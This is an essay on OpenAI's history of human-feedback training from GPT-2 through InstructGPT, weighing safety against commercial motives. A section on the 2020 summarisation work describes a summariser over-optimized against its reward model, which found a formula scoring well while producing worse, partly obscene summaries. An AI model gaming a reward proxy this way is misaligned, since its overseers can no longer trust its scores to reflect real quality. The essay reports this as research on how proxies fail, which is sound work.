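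Amodei wanted to go as fast as possible and then hold back the release, to increase OpenAI's lead over other developers. This was partly a safety argument, since OpenAI had warned about the dangers of GPT-2 and a lead would give it time to deal with those of its successors. But the argument does not depend on RLHF. Hao also writes that Amodei had come to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, a reason someone with no interest in alignment could share.

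Amodei has also given other explanations. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 itself convinced him about scaling, because it could pick up the pattern of English-to-French translation from five examples. He told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had held two beliefs especially strongly: that more computing would keep making models better, almost without end, and that scaling alone was not enough. He presented them as separate beliefs. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* attributes the decision to train GPT-3 partly to scaling laws, the founders' own finding that models improve predictably with more size and data. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that OpenAI's leaders had been "on board" with the scaling hypothesis, so they did not need RLHF as a reason to build larger models.

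Anthropic's founders also benefit from an account in which scaling began as safety work, because they now sell large language models while presenting themselves as unusually careful about them. Amodei's personal website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with co-inventing RLHF. But his 2024 remark wasn't purely flattering, since it gave a quotation to critics who already blamed this group for speeding up AI development in the name of safety.

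The claim is probably about right for Amodei and the safety researchers around him at the time of GPT-2, when he told a journalist much the same thing. It's much less convincing for GPT-3, and it's wrong as an account of OpenAI as a whole. At least four influential people at the company favoured a huge model, and only one of them is on record as wanting it for human feedback.

This makes it hard to say how much OpenAI spent on alignment in these years. If the safety team did the scaling research, as Olah said, it used its staff and computing to make models more capable as well as to work on human feedback. Altman and Sutskever could have approved a large budget for the team to get GPT-3, so a large budget wouldn't show that the company cared a lot about safety.

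### Investors arrive

OpenAI's leaders had lacked a plan. In 2018, according to Rivlin (2025), Altman called Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, in a panic. "We knew why we wanted to do it," Altman said of OpenAI's work. "But we had no idea how." Its researchers had spent their time on AI that played video games and on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also unhappy.

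In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit. According to Big Think's introduction to an interview with Hao, Altman's side argued that only a for-profit company could raise the money needed for artificial general intelligence. Opponents feared that private capital would get in the way of OpenAI's purpose of benefiting humanity. The dispute was not about RLHF, which cost very little by comparison.

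Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Hao says Bill Gates was the only holdout among the Microsoft figures considering the deal. He was unimpressed by the video games and the robotic hand, and wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. Some OpenAI researchers thought a larger GPT-2, trained on more data and on tasks closer to what he wanted, might persuade him. They flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show him one, and he was convinced just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft also supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips for training AI, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3.

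From then on, OpenAI's executives had a commercial reason to want language models that did what people asked. The investment might explain why the RLHF work on language continued, but it can't explain why it began, because Christiano was trying it in 2017 and Irving had a team by 2018. Summarising documents and answering questions were the sort of thing Gates had asked for, and they were also good tasks for testing human feedback, so the same work could please an investor and help OpenAI study alignment.

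The Microsoft deal seems to have divided OpenAI's staff. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report from May 2021 in which two people familiar with Anthropic's founding said the split followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the deal. If so, some of the people who had worked on RLHF and GPT-3 no longer agreed with the company about what the work was for, so their reasons for doing it are a poor guide to the company's reasons for funding it.

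### Better summaries, and what happens when a model tries too hard

Irving left for DeepMind in 2019, and Christiano took over the team, by then called Reflection. The team returned to the summaries that had gone wrong. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported the results in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (September 2020), three months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. They thanked Irving for guidance on earlier versions of the project, which suggests that the work began well before OpenAI had a language product.

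This time the researchers trained on Reddit posts alone. They avoided news because copying an article's first three sentences works so well that labellers preferred those sentences to the human-written summary. Copying does badly on Reddit posts, so a good score would mean the model had learned to summarise. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. This material suited the researchers' question, but a company planning a summarising product would have been unlikely to choose it, especially as the researchers warned that it often contained offensive content.

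They also put much more effort into collecting feedback. OpenAI used about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, according to its announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, contractors wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. In one test, contractors agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

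The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The larger RLHF model reached about 70%, or 65% after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, because its summaries were longer and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. Both RLHF models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although neither had been fine-tuned on any.

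The researchers then tested how far they could optimize against the reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of it, weakening the drift penalty each time to optimize more strongly for the score. People liked the summaries more after a little optimization. As optimization increased, the predicted scores kept rising but people's opinion of the summaries fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

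One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with an obscene plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an awkward roommate used almost the same words, as if it had found one formula that scored well with the reward model and was applying it to every post. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that optimizing for ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, causes the same problem sooner.

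The experiment looks more like a study of how a stand-in for human judgement fails than like product development. Christiano had been writing about that problem since before he joined OpenAI. The researchers went well past the best setting, published the embarrassing samples and compared how quickly different measures break down. A product team would also need to know when to stop training, but it would probably have been satisfied with finding the best setting.

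"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives both long-term safety and practical reasons for the work. It describes its methods as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". It says that a summariser's made-up facts are easy to catch and do little harm, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems will likely be subtler and more dangerous. A later passage on social effects describes the research as "primarily motivated" by the benefits of aligning machine learning with its designers' preferences, and its first example of misalignment is YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait. OpenAI's announcement places the project within "our work on safety" and gives the short-term aim of testing whether human feedback could improve performance on useful tasks.

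The researchers' goals for future work lean more clearly towards alignment. They were "particularly interested" in tasks where people can't easily judge the output, and suggested training AI systems to help judge it, as in the old plan for amplification. They also listed uses with plenty of commercial appeal, including dialogue, translation and answering questions.

The work had become more expensive since the $60 Atari runs of 2017. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one specialised chip running for 320 days. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, this would cost about $23,000. The contractors also put in thousands of hours, and the researchers spent a good deal of time on checking. These were still small sums for a company that had just received $1 billion, and OpenAI could present them as a bargain because human feedback gave better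 results on a specific task than a much larger model did.

By then, an executive could see the appeal of RLHF without caring about misaligned AI, because a small model trained on people's preferences had beaten one ten times its size at a task customers might pay for. Christiano, who said his purpose was to make harder alignment research possible, later described the summarisation paper as polishing the 2019 result until it seemed "production-ready".

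## 2020 to 2021: GPT-3 goes on sale and the alignment team proposes to train it

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 on June 11, 2020, three months before Christiano's team published its summarisation results. Developers could send text through the API, and GPT-3 would return a continuation. From then on, people at OpenAI could propose RLHF as something that might benefit customers, and could consider sales when deciding whether to fund it.

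### Why OpenAI wanted something to sell

OpenAI (2020) explained the decision in a launch post signed by Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. They wrote that commercial products were one way to make sure the company had enough money to develop artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone. They also expected to learn what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world, which would help OpenAI deploy more powerful ones safely.

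The post also explained why OpenAI was selling access to its models instead of publishing them. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Most organisations couldn't have afforded to run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but not someone who misused their own copy of a model.

On launch day, Sam Altman told Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, that a Walt Disney line was a sort of axiom at OpenAI: "We don't make movies to make money, we make money to make more movies." Vanian pointed out that AI researchers might accuse OpenAI of selling out, so Altman had a reason to present revenue as a means to something else, though he may well have believed it too. On this view, a better product pays for more research, so an executive could approve RLHF purely to raise sales and still think of it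 as serving the mission. Altman's remark therefore does little to explain why OpenAI funded RLHF in particular.

In the launch post, OpenAI told customers that they could improve the API's performance on a specific task by supplying examples, or by "learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". OpenAI last updated the post in September 2020, so its leaders had seen a commercial use for RLHF by then at the latest. They did not present it there as a safety measure. When they answered questions about misuse and bias, they described usage guidelines, monitoring, further research and reviews of customers' applications, but not training on human feedback.

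This is some of the best evidence from 2020 that OpenAI invested in RLHF as product development, because people responsible for the product wrote it at the time. But they were offering to let each customer adapt GPT-3 to their own task, whereas InstructGPT changed the model that everyone used. Ouyang and colleagues later made nearly the same distinction between ordinary commercial fine-tuning and alignment research.

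### Selling a model that only continues text

Brockman told Vanian that customers would need "no machine learning expertise", but they did need to get used to a model that treated their requests as the beginning of a document. In an example OpenAI later published, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

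Jan Leike, who by then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. A line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises there. InstructGPT's answer to the same prompt began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

Customers could get useful work out of GPT-3 by presenting a request as an unfinished document that the right answer would complete. Long Ouyang told Arize that to get a summary, they might paste in a few articles with their summaries, add the article they wanted summarised and finish with "TL;DR". Welinder, who ran OpenAI's product work, gave other examples in *Peter & Boris*, a February 2022 Weights & Biases podcast interview. For a translation, customers could write pairs of sentences labelled "German:" and "English:" and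 leave the last one blank. For a good recipe, they had to start writing in the style of a food blog. Andrew Mayne, a novelist and programmer who was one of the first users, was so good at this that OpenAI's staff called him "the prompt whisperer".

Welinder estimated that GPT-3 did the right thing perhaps 30–50% of the time on some tasks. That was good enough for companies selling copywriting tools, whose software produced about five product descriptions and let the writer pick the best, but not for programs that needed one correct answer every time. OpenAI could also fine-tune GPT-3 on a customer's own examples, and a few customers had such models within about six months of the launch. Welinder said a few hundred examples could improve accuracy a lot, but the customer had to put them together and the resulting model was specialised for one task.

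Although prompts were difficult to write, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API by late September 2020 and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). RLHF was evidently not needed to create interest in the product, but it could have helped people who got access and then found the model frustrating. Users still had plenty to learn about writing prompts nine months after the launch, when OpenAI's technical director, Ashley Pilipiszyn, taught a session on prompt design for Girl Geek X.

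### The alignment team's proposal

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a model that takes plain instructions, but the idea of using RLHF to make one seems to have come from the alignment team. Ouyang told Arize that the idea came "immediately on the heels" of GPT-3's release through the API. The team had already tried RLHF on narrower tasks to see if it would work, and OpenAI was now serving a general-purpose model to the public. According to Ryan Lowe, Christiano wrote the original Google Doc proposing the project while managing the team.

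Like Ouyang, Lowe was looking back after ChatGPT's success. But he had little to gain from crediting Christiano, since he had led much of the work himself and Christiano had left the company two years earlier. If their account is right, the people who chose the project had been developing RLHF for safety reasons, and the person who wrote the proposal had the longest record of worrying about future AI.

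The alignment team doesn't seem to have seen a sharp difference between its work and making GPT-3 more useful. Ouyang said that the team was not necessarily trying to make models better, although that sometimes happened as a side effect. In the same interview, he described the project's goal as training the model to be "a useful assistant or a useful tool", which could also describe a product goal. He apparently considered it an alignment problem when a model answered a question with more questions, because it wasn't doing what people wanted.

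Christiano did not mention the proposal in his own account, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote only that some people on the team began applying the summarisation results in production and that Lowe ended up leading them. He was answering critics, so he may have preferred to focus on the research.

The same essay does suggest why someone with his aims would want RLHF in a product. Christiano thought researchers who take an idea from theory to practice learn things that will help them implement later alignment methods, even very different ones. He objected to the idea that alignment researchers should avoid any problem whose solution would also make AI more useful, because he expected researchers who did so to struggle later when they had to put their methods into practice.

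It is much less clear what OpenAI's executives thought of the proposal. Lowe mentioned the Google Doc without quoting it. In these accounts, neither he nor Ouyang, Christiano or Welinder gave a budget for the project or named the person who approved it. Without an internal memo or budget, a reader can only infer the executives' reasons from what they allowed and what they later assigned more staff to.

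Jacob Hilton, a researcher who worked on InstructGPT, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022) that OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left researchers to choose their own directions. In his opinion, the company deployed models to earn revenue and to learn, including about safety. Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of the post, and in March 2026 Hilton added a warning that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. He also said he no longer held many of the post's opinions. His description of how researchers chose their work is still believable because it fits what Ouyang and Lowe said about this project.

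### Who stayed to do the work

The team that made the proposal soon lost two of RLHF's most senior supporters. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that they left after differences over OpenAI's direction following the Microsoft deal. Christiano left at the start of 2021, saying he wanted to go back to theoretical research.

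Hilton wrote that the Reflection team was OpenAI's main alignment group at the time, apart from the researchers studying how neural networks work inside. Of its seven members at the end of 2020, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none were at Anthropic. These figures don't support the idea that the safety researchers quit over the sale of GPT-3 and left RLHF to people with commercial aims.

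Hilton identified the seven as people listed on the summarisation paper, which has nine authors. Amodei is one of the nine and left for Anthropic, so Hilton can't have been counting him as a member of the team. The RLHF work therefore lost an influential supporter, but most of the researchers who had been doing it stayed. Hilton cautioned that the split was more complicated than he could explain, and he gave no causes for it, so his figures can't show whether people had argued about the API.

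If the RLHF researchers had strongly objected to selling GPT-3, some of them would probably have gone to Anthropic too. None did, which suggests they could accept commercial release. That would be consistent with their recent proposal to improve the product, though they may also have had personal reasons for staying.

Leike, who took over the alignment team from Christiano, had co-written the 2017 RLHF paper while at DeepMind and had presented it there as work on technical AI safety. OpenAI could have given the team to a product manager but chose another alignment researcher. This is modest evidence that the company wanted the team to keep doing alignment research.

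Chris Olah led OpenAI's research on the inner workings of neural networks until he left to co-found Anthropic. Hilton wrote that most of this research then stopped, even though several members of Olah's team stayed at OpenAI. This may be partly because the company kept the alignment research that improved its product and let the rest go. But few people in the world could have led Olah's research, and groups often break up simply because their founder leaves.

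More people worked on alignment at OpenAI after the split. In August 2022, Hilton counted roughly 30 alignment researchers there, 15 policy researchers and 100 people working on making models more capable. He warned that the categories were loose, and the 30 included people improving OpenAI's current models. Even so, it was a large increase from a main group of seven, and it came while the team's work was becoming part of the product. The growth is consistent with executives becoming more generous once they saw commercial value in alignment, but also with their taking Leike's harder problems seriously.

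### A product branch and a research branch

In January 2021, seven months after the API launch, OpenAI released an early version of InstructGPT to customers as a beta. People could use it in the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it took the customer prompts for later training from the Playground, after its annotators had removed personal information. By using the beta, customers therefore helped determine what the model should be good at.

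Lowe's production work eventually became a separate team. Christiano didn't say when, but by the summer of 2022 Hilton was describing two groups that he said worked closely together. One tried to make deployed models as aligned as possible, and the other looked for ways to align models beyond human supervision.

Before Christiano left, his team had begun the second kind of work, on tasks where people needed AI systems to help with parts of the job. This led to the book-summary project that OpenAI published in September 2021. A contractor would need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. The researchers therefore split each book into sections, had a model summarise those, and had it summarise the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the whole book.

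This was a small-scale version of what Christiano had been proposing for years. A company interested only in a better assistant would have had less reason to fund this kind of research. Five of the seven authors, including Ouyang and Lowe, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so some of the same researchers were both improving the product and preparing for more capable AI. Commercial interest is still hard to rule out, because Bill Gates had wanted a model that could digest books even before Microsoft invested.

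### What the product staff wanted

Welinder gave the clearest account from OpenAI's product side. He said OpenAI developed InstructGPT because users had trouble with prompts: in the year and a half since the API's launch, "we saw people struggling with this a lot". Elsewhere in the interview he said OpenAI had found that people wanted to tell models what to do in ordinary language, and had made the models work more like that.

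The dates don't quite fit Welinder's account. InstructGPT was already in beta seven months after the API launched, and Ouyang remembered the team having the idea almost immediately, so a year and a half of complaints can't have started the project. Several companies were already testing the API when it launched and could have complained sooner, but Welinder was probably simplifying the timeline. The complaints do help explain why OpenAI kept improving InstructGPT and made it the default in January 2022.

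Welinder's second reason for the investment was that GPT-3 sometimes produced surprising outputs, such as a very dark or biased continuation of an innocent sentence. He discussed this under the heading of safety, which could support the alignment reading, but he also said that safety and capability go together, because a model becomes "a better product when you can control it better". He was talking about problems customers had with GPT-3 and said nothing about future systems.

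OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did connect the work to future AI. He told Fortune (2022) that alignment was "critical to the mission of OpenAI", which wanted to build general-purpose AI that was safe as well as smart. As a co-founder, he could speak for the company's leadership, unlike Ouyang or Lowe. But he said this on the day OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a year after the beta began, so it shows how the leadership wanted people to see the project rather than why they had approved it.

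The InstructGPT paper lists both Welinder and Fraser Kelton, OpenAI's former head of product, as authors. This shows that product staff contributed, which would be a little unusual for pure research, but not whether they set the requirements. Kelton's recollections suggest they may not have. In Hallway Chat's *ChatGPT, One year anniversary reflections*, he described research and product development as separate organisations with separate plans. Researchers would finish something and toss it "over the fence" to people who turned it into an API or another service. He said ChatGPT was the first project to bring the two groups together.

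Kelton had a reason to exaggerate the earlier separation, because he was explaining what made ChatGPT special, and the example under discussion was the image generator DALL-E. InstructGPT may have involved more cooperation than he implied. But if he was broadly right, product managers are more likely to have supported the project and received its results than to have directed it.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, came closest to explaining the company's priorities. He told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that base models were hard to prompt and that people at OpenAI had been working to make them easier to use. He said that by the time GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, instruction following was OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort "because those were the models that were being deployed into production".

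Schulman had no obvious reason to overstate the importance of products, and his explanation strongly suggests that by 2022 the project had high standing because OpenAI was selling the results. This is consistent with Ouyang's account of how the project began. An alignment team could have proposed the work in 2020 for its own reasons, and the company could have made it a priority later because customers used the results.

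### What customers were actually using

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in January 2022, it described RLHF as the core technique for training the models. It said in a footnote to the announcement that the versions on the API used the same human feedback data but a "slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

Late in 2022, OpenAI published an index of models for researchers, which described how it had trained models including text-davinci-002. It had used FeedME, a method without a reward model or PPO, to fine-tune them on answers written by people and on answers from other models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts that its author spent months discussing odd behaviour that RLHF had supposedly caused in text-davinci-002 before learning that OpenAI hadn't trained the model with RLHF. Scale,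 which supplied some of OpenAI's labellers, gave the same account of the training in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*.

The first beta was simpler still. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it came from supervised learning on some of the contractors' demonstrations.

| Instruction-following model | When customers could use it | Final training |
|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT beta | From January 2021 | Imitation of human-written answers |
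| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | From 2022 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | From shortly before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | PPO with a reward model |

If labellers rate ten answers to a prompt and give two of them a 7, FeedME trains the model to imitate only those two. In RLHF, the reward model can also learn from the difference between a 5 and a 2. It can then score answers that nobody has rated, which lets PPO correct the model's own mistakes during training.

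FeedME still has an advantage over imitating people. While discussing how someone might copy ChatGPT, Schulman pointed out that a model can have trouble learning from excellent human writing because it may be unable to produce anything similar. It is more likely to be able to produce something like a highly rated answer from a similar model.

For almost two years, OpenAI sold instruction-following models whose last stage of training did not use reinforcement learning. Customers' trouble with prompts gave the company a good reason to pay people to write and rate answers, but it explains the work on PPO less well, because Ouyang and colleagues were training models with PPO while OpenAI was selling different ones. If the company had wanted only a model that was easier to prompt, it could have stopped at training without reinforcement learning, at least for a while. The reinforcement learning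 looks more like research, whether its purpose was safety or finding out how well the method worked.

A company can also develop a better method while selling a simpler one, and OpenAI did eventually release a PPO model. Christiano thought the difference in quality between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest, which would have made the change less urgent commercially. The labelling budget cannot be divided neatly between research and product, because the same human feedback went into both. Beyond that feedback, PPO mainly required researchers' time and an amount of computing that was small compared with GPT-3's original training.

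The products may also have depended on reinforcement learning indirectly. When asked which models had written the highly rated answers used in FeedME, Leike replied that they were "a mix of previously trained models", with very few answers from base models, if any. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If many had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 was partly learning to copy their behaviour, and customers were benefiting from PPO before OpenAI sold them a model trained with it.

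## 2022: how OpenAI described and tested InstructGPT

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. In OpenAI's announcement, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who led the project, called this the first time the company's alignment research "has been applied to our product". In March, they and 18 colleagues published a paper with the full results. In August, Leike and two others described OpenAI's wider plans for alignment research and gave InstructGPT as their main example of progress so far.

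The January wording puts the research before the product, which matches the order of events since 2017, but it doesn't show why the company wanted to apply the research. Much of the announcement would have suited an ordinary product launch. Lowe and Leike wrote that InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, made up facts less often and maintained GPT-3's performance on academic tests. They suggested thinking of the training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but which prompts alone could not easily bring out. They discussed falsehoods, toxicity and bias, which customers might well complain about, and never mentioned AGI or systems more capable than people.

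The warnings are less typical of a launch. Lowe and Leike told customers that the models were far from fully safe and could produce sexual and violent content without being asked, and that a model trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse. In the press, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) relayed the news as progress on alignment.

### What the researchers meant by "aligned"

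Ouyang and colleagues admitted that the definition of alignment had long been "a vague and confusing topic". They wanted models to do what their users intended. This included explicit intentions, such as an instruction to keep an answer to two paragraphs, and implicit ones, since someone who asks a question presumably wants a true answer and no abuse. For testing, they adopted a 2021 definition by Amanda Askell and others, under which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty depends on whether a model says what it believes, but the researchers couldn't read a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true.

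The first part of this definition came from a 2018 paper that Leike co-wrote at DeepMind, two years before OpenAI had an API, so the researchers didn't invent it to make a product sound like safety work. But it is so broad that almost any improvement in following customers' instructions counts as alignment. The researchers wrote that they aimed at users' apparent intentions "for simplicity", and that intentions differ from people's interests or values.

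OpenAI's researchers also specified whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. The model reflected the choices of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. It also reflected the priorities of customers, whom OpenAI had picked from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The researchers warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people might not want. An alignment researcher would have a clear reason to raise this, but it would be odd for a product team to publish it about its own customers.

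### Customers' prompts and contractors' judgements

Each of the three training stages needed its own set of prompts.

| Training stage | Prompts that labellers wrote | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Training the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | None | 31,144 |

Labellers had to write most of the first set of prompts because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. They based some of these prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access to the API, so customers' plans influenced the labellers' work too.

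Of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. Only 4.2% were requests for a summary, the task the team had spent most of the previous three years on. The tasks had therefore moved a long way towards what customers wanted. But a researcher who wanted to know whether RLHF worked outside a narrow task would have welcomed the same variety, so the shift doesn't show that the purpose had changed too.

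The researchers took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. The limit suggests that they wanted a model that worked for everyone rather than one that favored OpenAI's biggest customers. That was a research goal, but it also made sense for a general-purpose product.

OpenAI chose labellers with a screening test. Candidates had to recognise sensitive material, write careful answers to difficult prompts and rank outputs much as the researchers did, with a rough pass mark of 75% agreement. Once hired, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all using a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A larger reward model was less stable and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

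### What they found

The preference results below compare the largest InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of the same size. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference on customers' prompts | Labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points) |
| The same, with worked examples added to GPT-3's prompt | Labellers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points) |
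| Made-up facts in tasks such as summarising a given text | 21% for InstructGPT, 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic outputs after an instruction to be respectful | About 25% fewer from InstructGPT |
| Toxic outputs with no such instruction | About the same |
| Bias in two sets of paired sentences | No significant improvement |

Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make it follow instructions. Even with the best text they found, labellers still preferred the small InstructGPT. The test prompts came from people who were using early versions of InstructGPT, which might have favoured it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

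This finding was useful for both product development and alignment research. A model with a hundredth of the parameters is much cheaper to run, so a company could offer customers something they liked better at a lower cost. It also supported the researchers' argument that alignment training, which used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, was a more efficient way to improve models than making them larger.

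InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness were weaker than the paper's introduction suggested. There, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common myths. Later in the paper, they called the improvements in human ratings "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains. In the later conference version, they replaced "about twice as often" with "more often".

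InstructGPT also produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when the researchers told it to be as biased and offensive as possible. The bias tests used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that calls the mechanic "she", and an unbiased model should rate both as equally likely. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and telling it to be respectful made it favour one version more strongly. The researchers thought it might have become more certain of its choices, whether or not they fitted a stereotype.

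The detailed reporting of these failures is better evidence that the researchers took their work seriously than that OpenAI had funded it for safety. A company interested only in selling the model would have had little reason to publish them in such detail, but OpenAI was also a research laboratory that wanted to impress other researchers, who expect papers to report failures.

### Measuring success

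The researchers tested models on customers' prompts and mainly measured how often labellers preferred each model's answers, much as a product team would have done. In 2020 the same alignment team had deliberately over-trained its summariser to see how a stand-in for human judgement fails. For InstructGPT, the researchers varied the drift penalty, β, found that people rated the answers best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02, and used 0.02. They may have felt that the 2020 work had already shown how the stand-in fails, but one would expect people trying to make a good assistant to look for the best setting.

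OpenAI's researchers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that they had trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic tasks with instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time (±4 points for each). The researchers explained this result by what customers used the models for. Academic collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

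InstructGPT's handling of unfamiliar tasks was more relevant to future AI. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little involved computer code, but InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about a program. The researchers found this exciting because people can't supervise an AI system on every task it performs. A model that learns the general idea of doing what it is asked might also do so on tasks where nobody has checked its work.

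However, OpenAI illustrated this finding with a few hand-picked prompts and did not measure it systematically. It did measure how well the reward model predicted the choices of labellers outside its training data, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%. Both results matter for alignment, but the first is more relevant to future systems.

One of the instructions to labellers seems to have made the product worse. The researchers asked them to reward humility about the limits of a model's knowledge, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. The instruction fits a concern with honesty better than a wish to please customers, though customers value honest uncertainty too.

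### Helpfulness in training, truthfulness in evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. In the final evaluations, they had labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about", they wrote.

If a user asked for something harmful, a labeller working on the training data would tend to favour the answer that provided it. The researchers thought that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. They had put off training the models to refuse because it involved difficult decisions about when a request is harmful. For instance, a customer might want toxic text to train a filter that detects it. A model that learns to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

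Putting helpfulness first looks like a product decision, because customers dislike refusals. It could also be a research decision, because researchers may want to find out whether a model can learn what its user intends before they study when it should override those intentions.

The change of priorities is harder to explain if the researchers cared only about customers' satisfaction, because they chose to judge the model by a standard it was less likely to meet than the one they had trained it on. But they still used customer service as a guide for borderline cases, telling labellers to pick the answer they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task".

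The sentence about what the researchers "really care about" is therefore good evidence of their concerns, but not of what OpenAI's spending produced. The training data produced a model that prioritized the user's request, and OpenAI used the same data for the models it sold.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is what developers lose or spend to make an AI system aligned. The term comes from alignment research. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with the tax, persuading developers to accept it or reducing it. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into worse performance, the money and effort that alignment takes, and delay before release.

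For InstructGPT, the worry was performance. After PPO, the largest model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the text from GPT-3's original training. These are the scores when each prompt included worked examples:

| Public test | GPT-3 | After PPO alone | After PPO with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
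| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

To the adjusted score that RLHF ordinarily increases, the researchers added a second term:

training goal = average adjusted score + γ × average log-probability of original training text

The new term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, which helps it keep what it learned in its original training. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pieces of text from the original training as PPO answers. They also tried increasing the drift penalty instead, using the smallest model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty didn't restore the lost performance, and it made the model's answers score much worse with the reward model.

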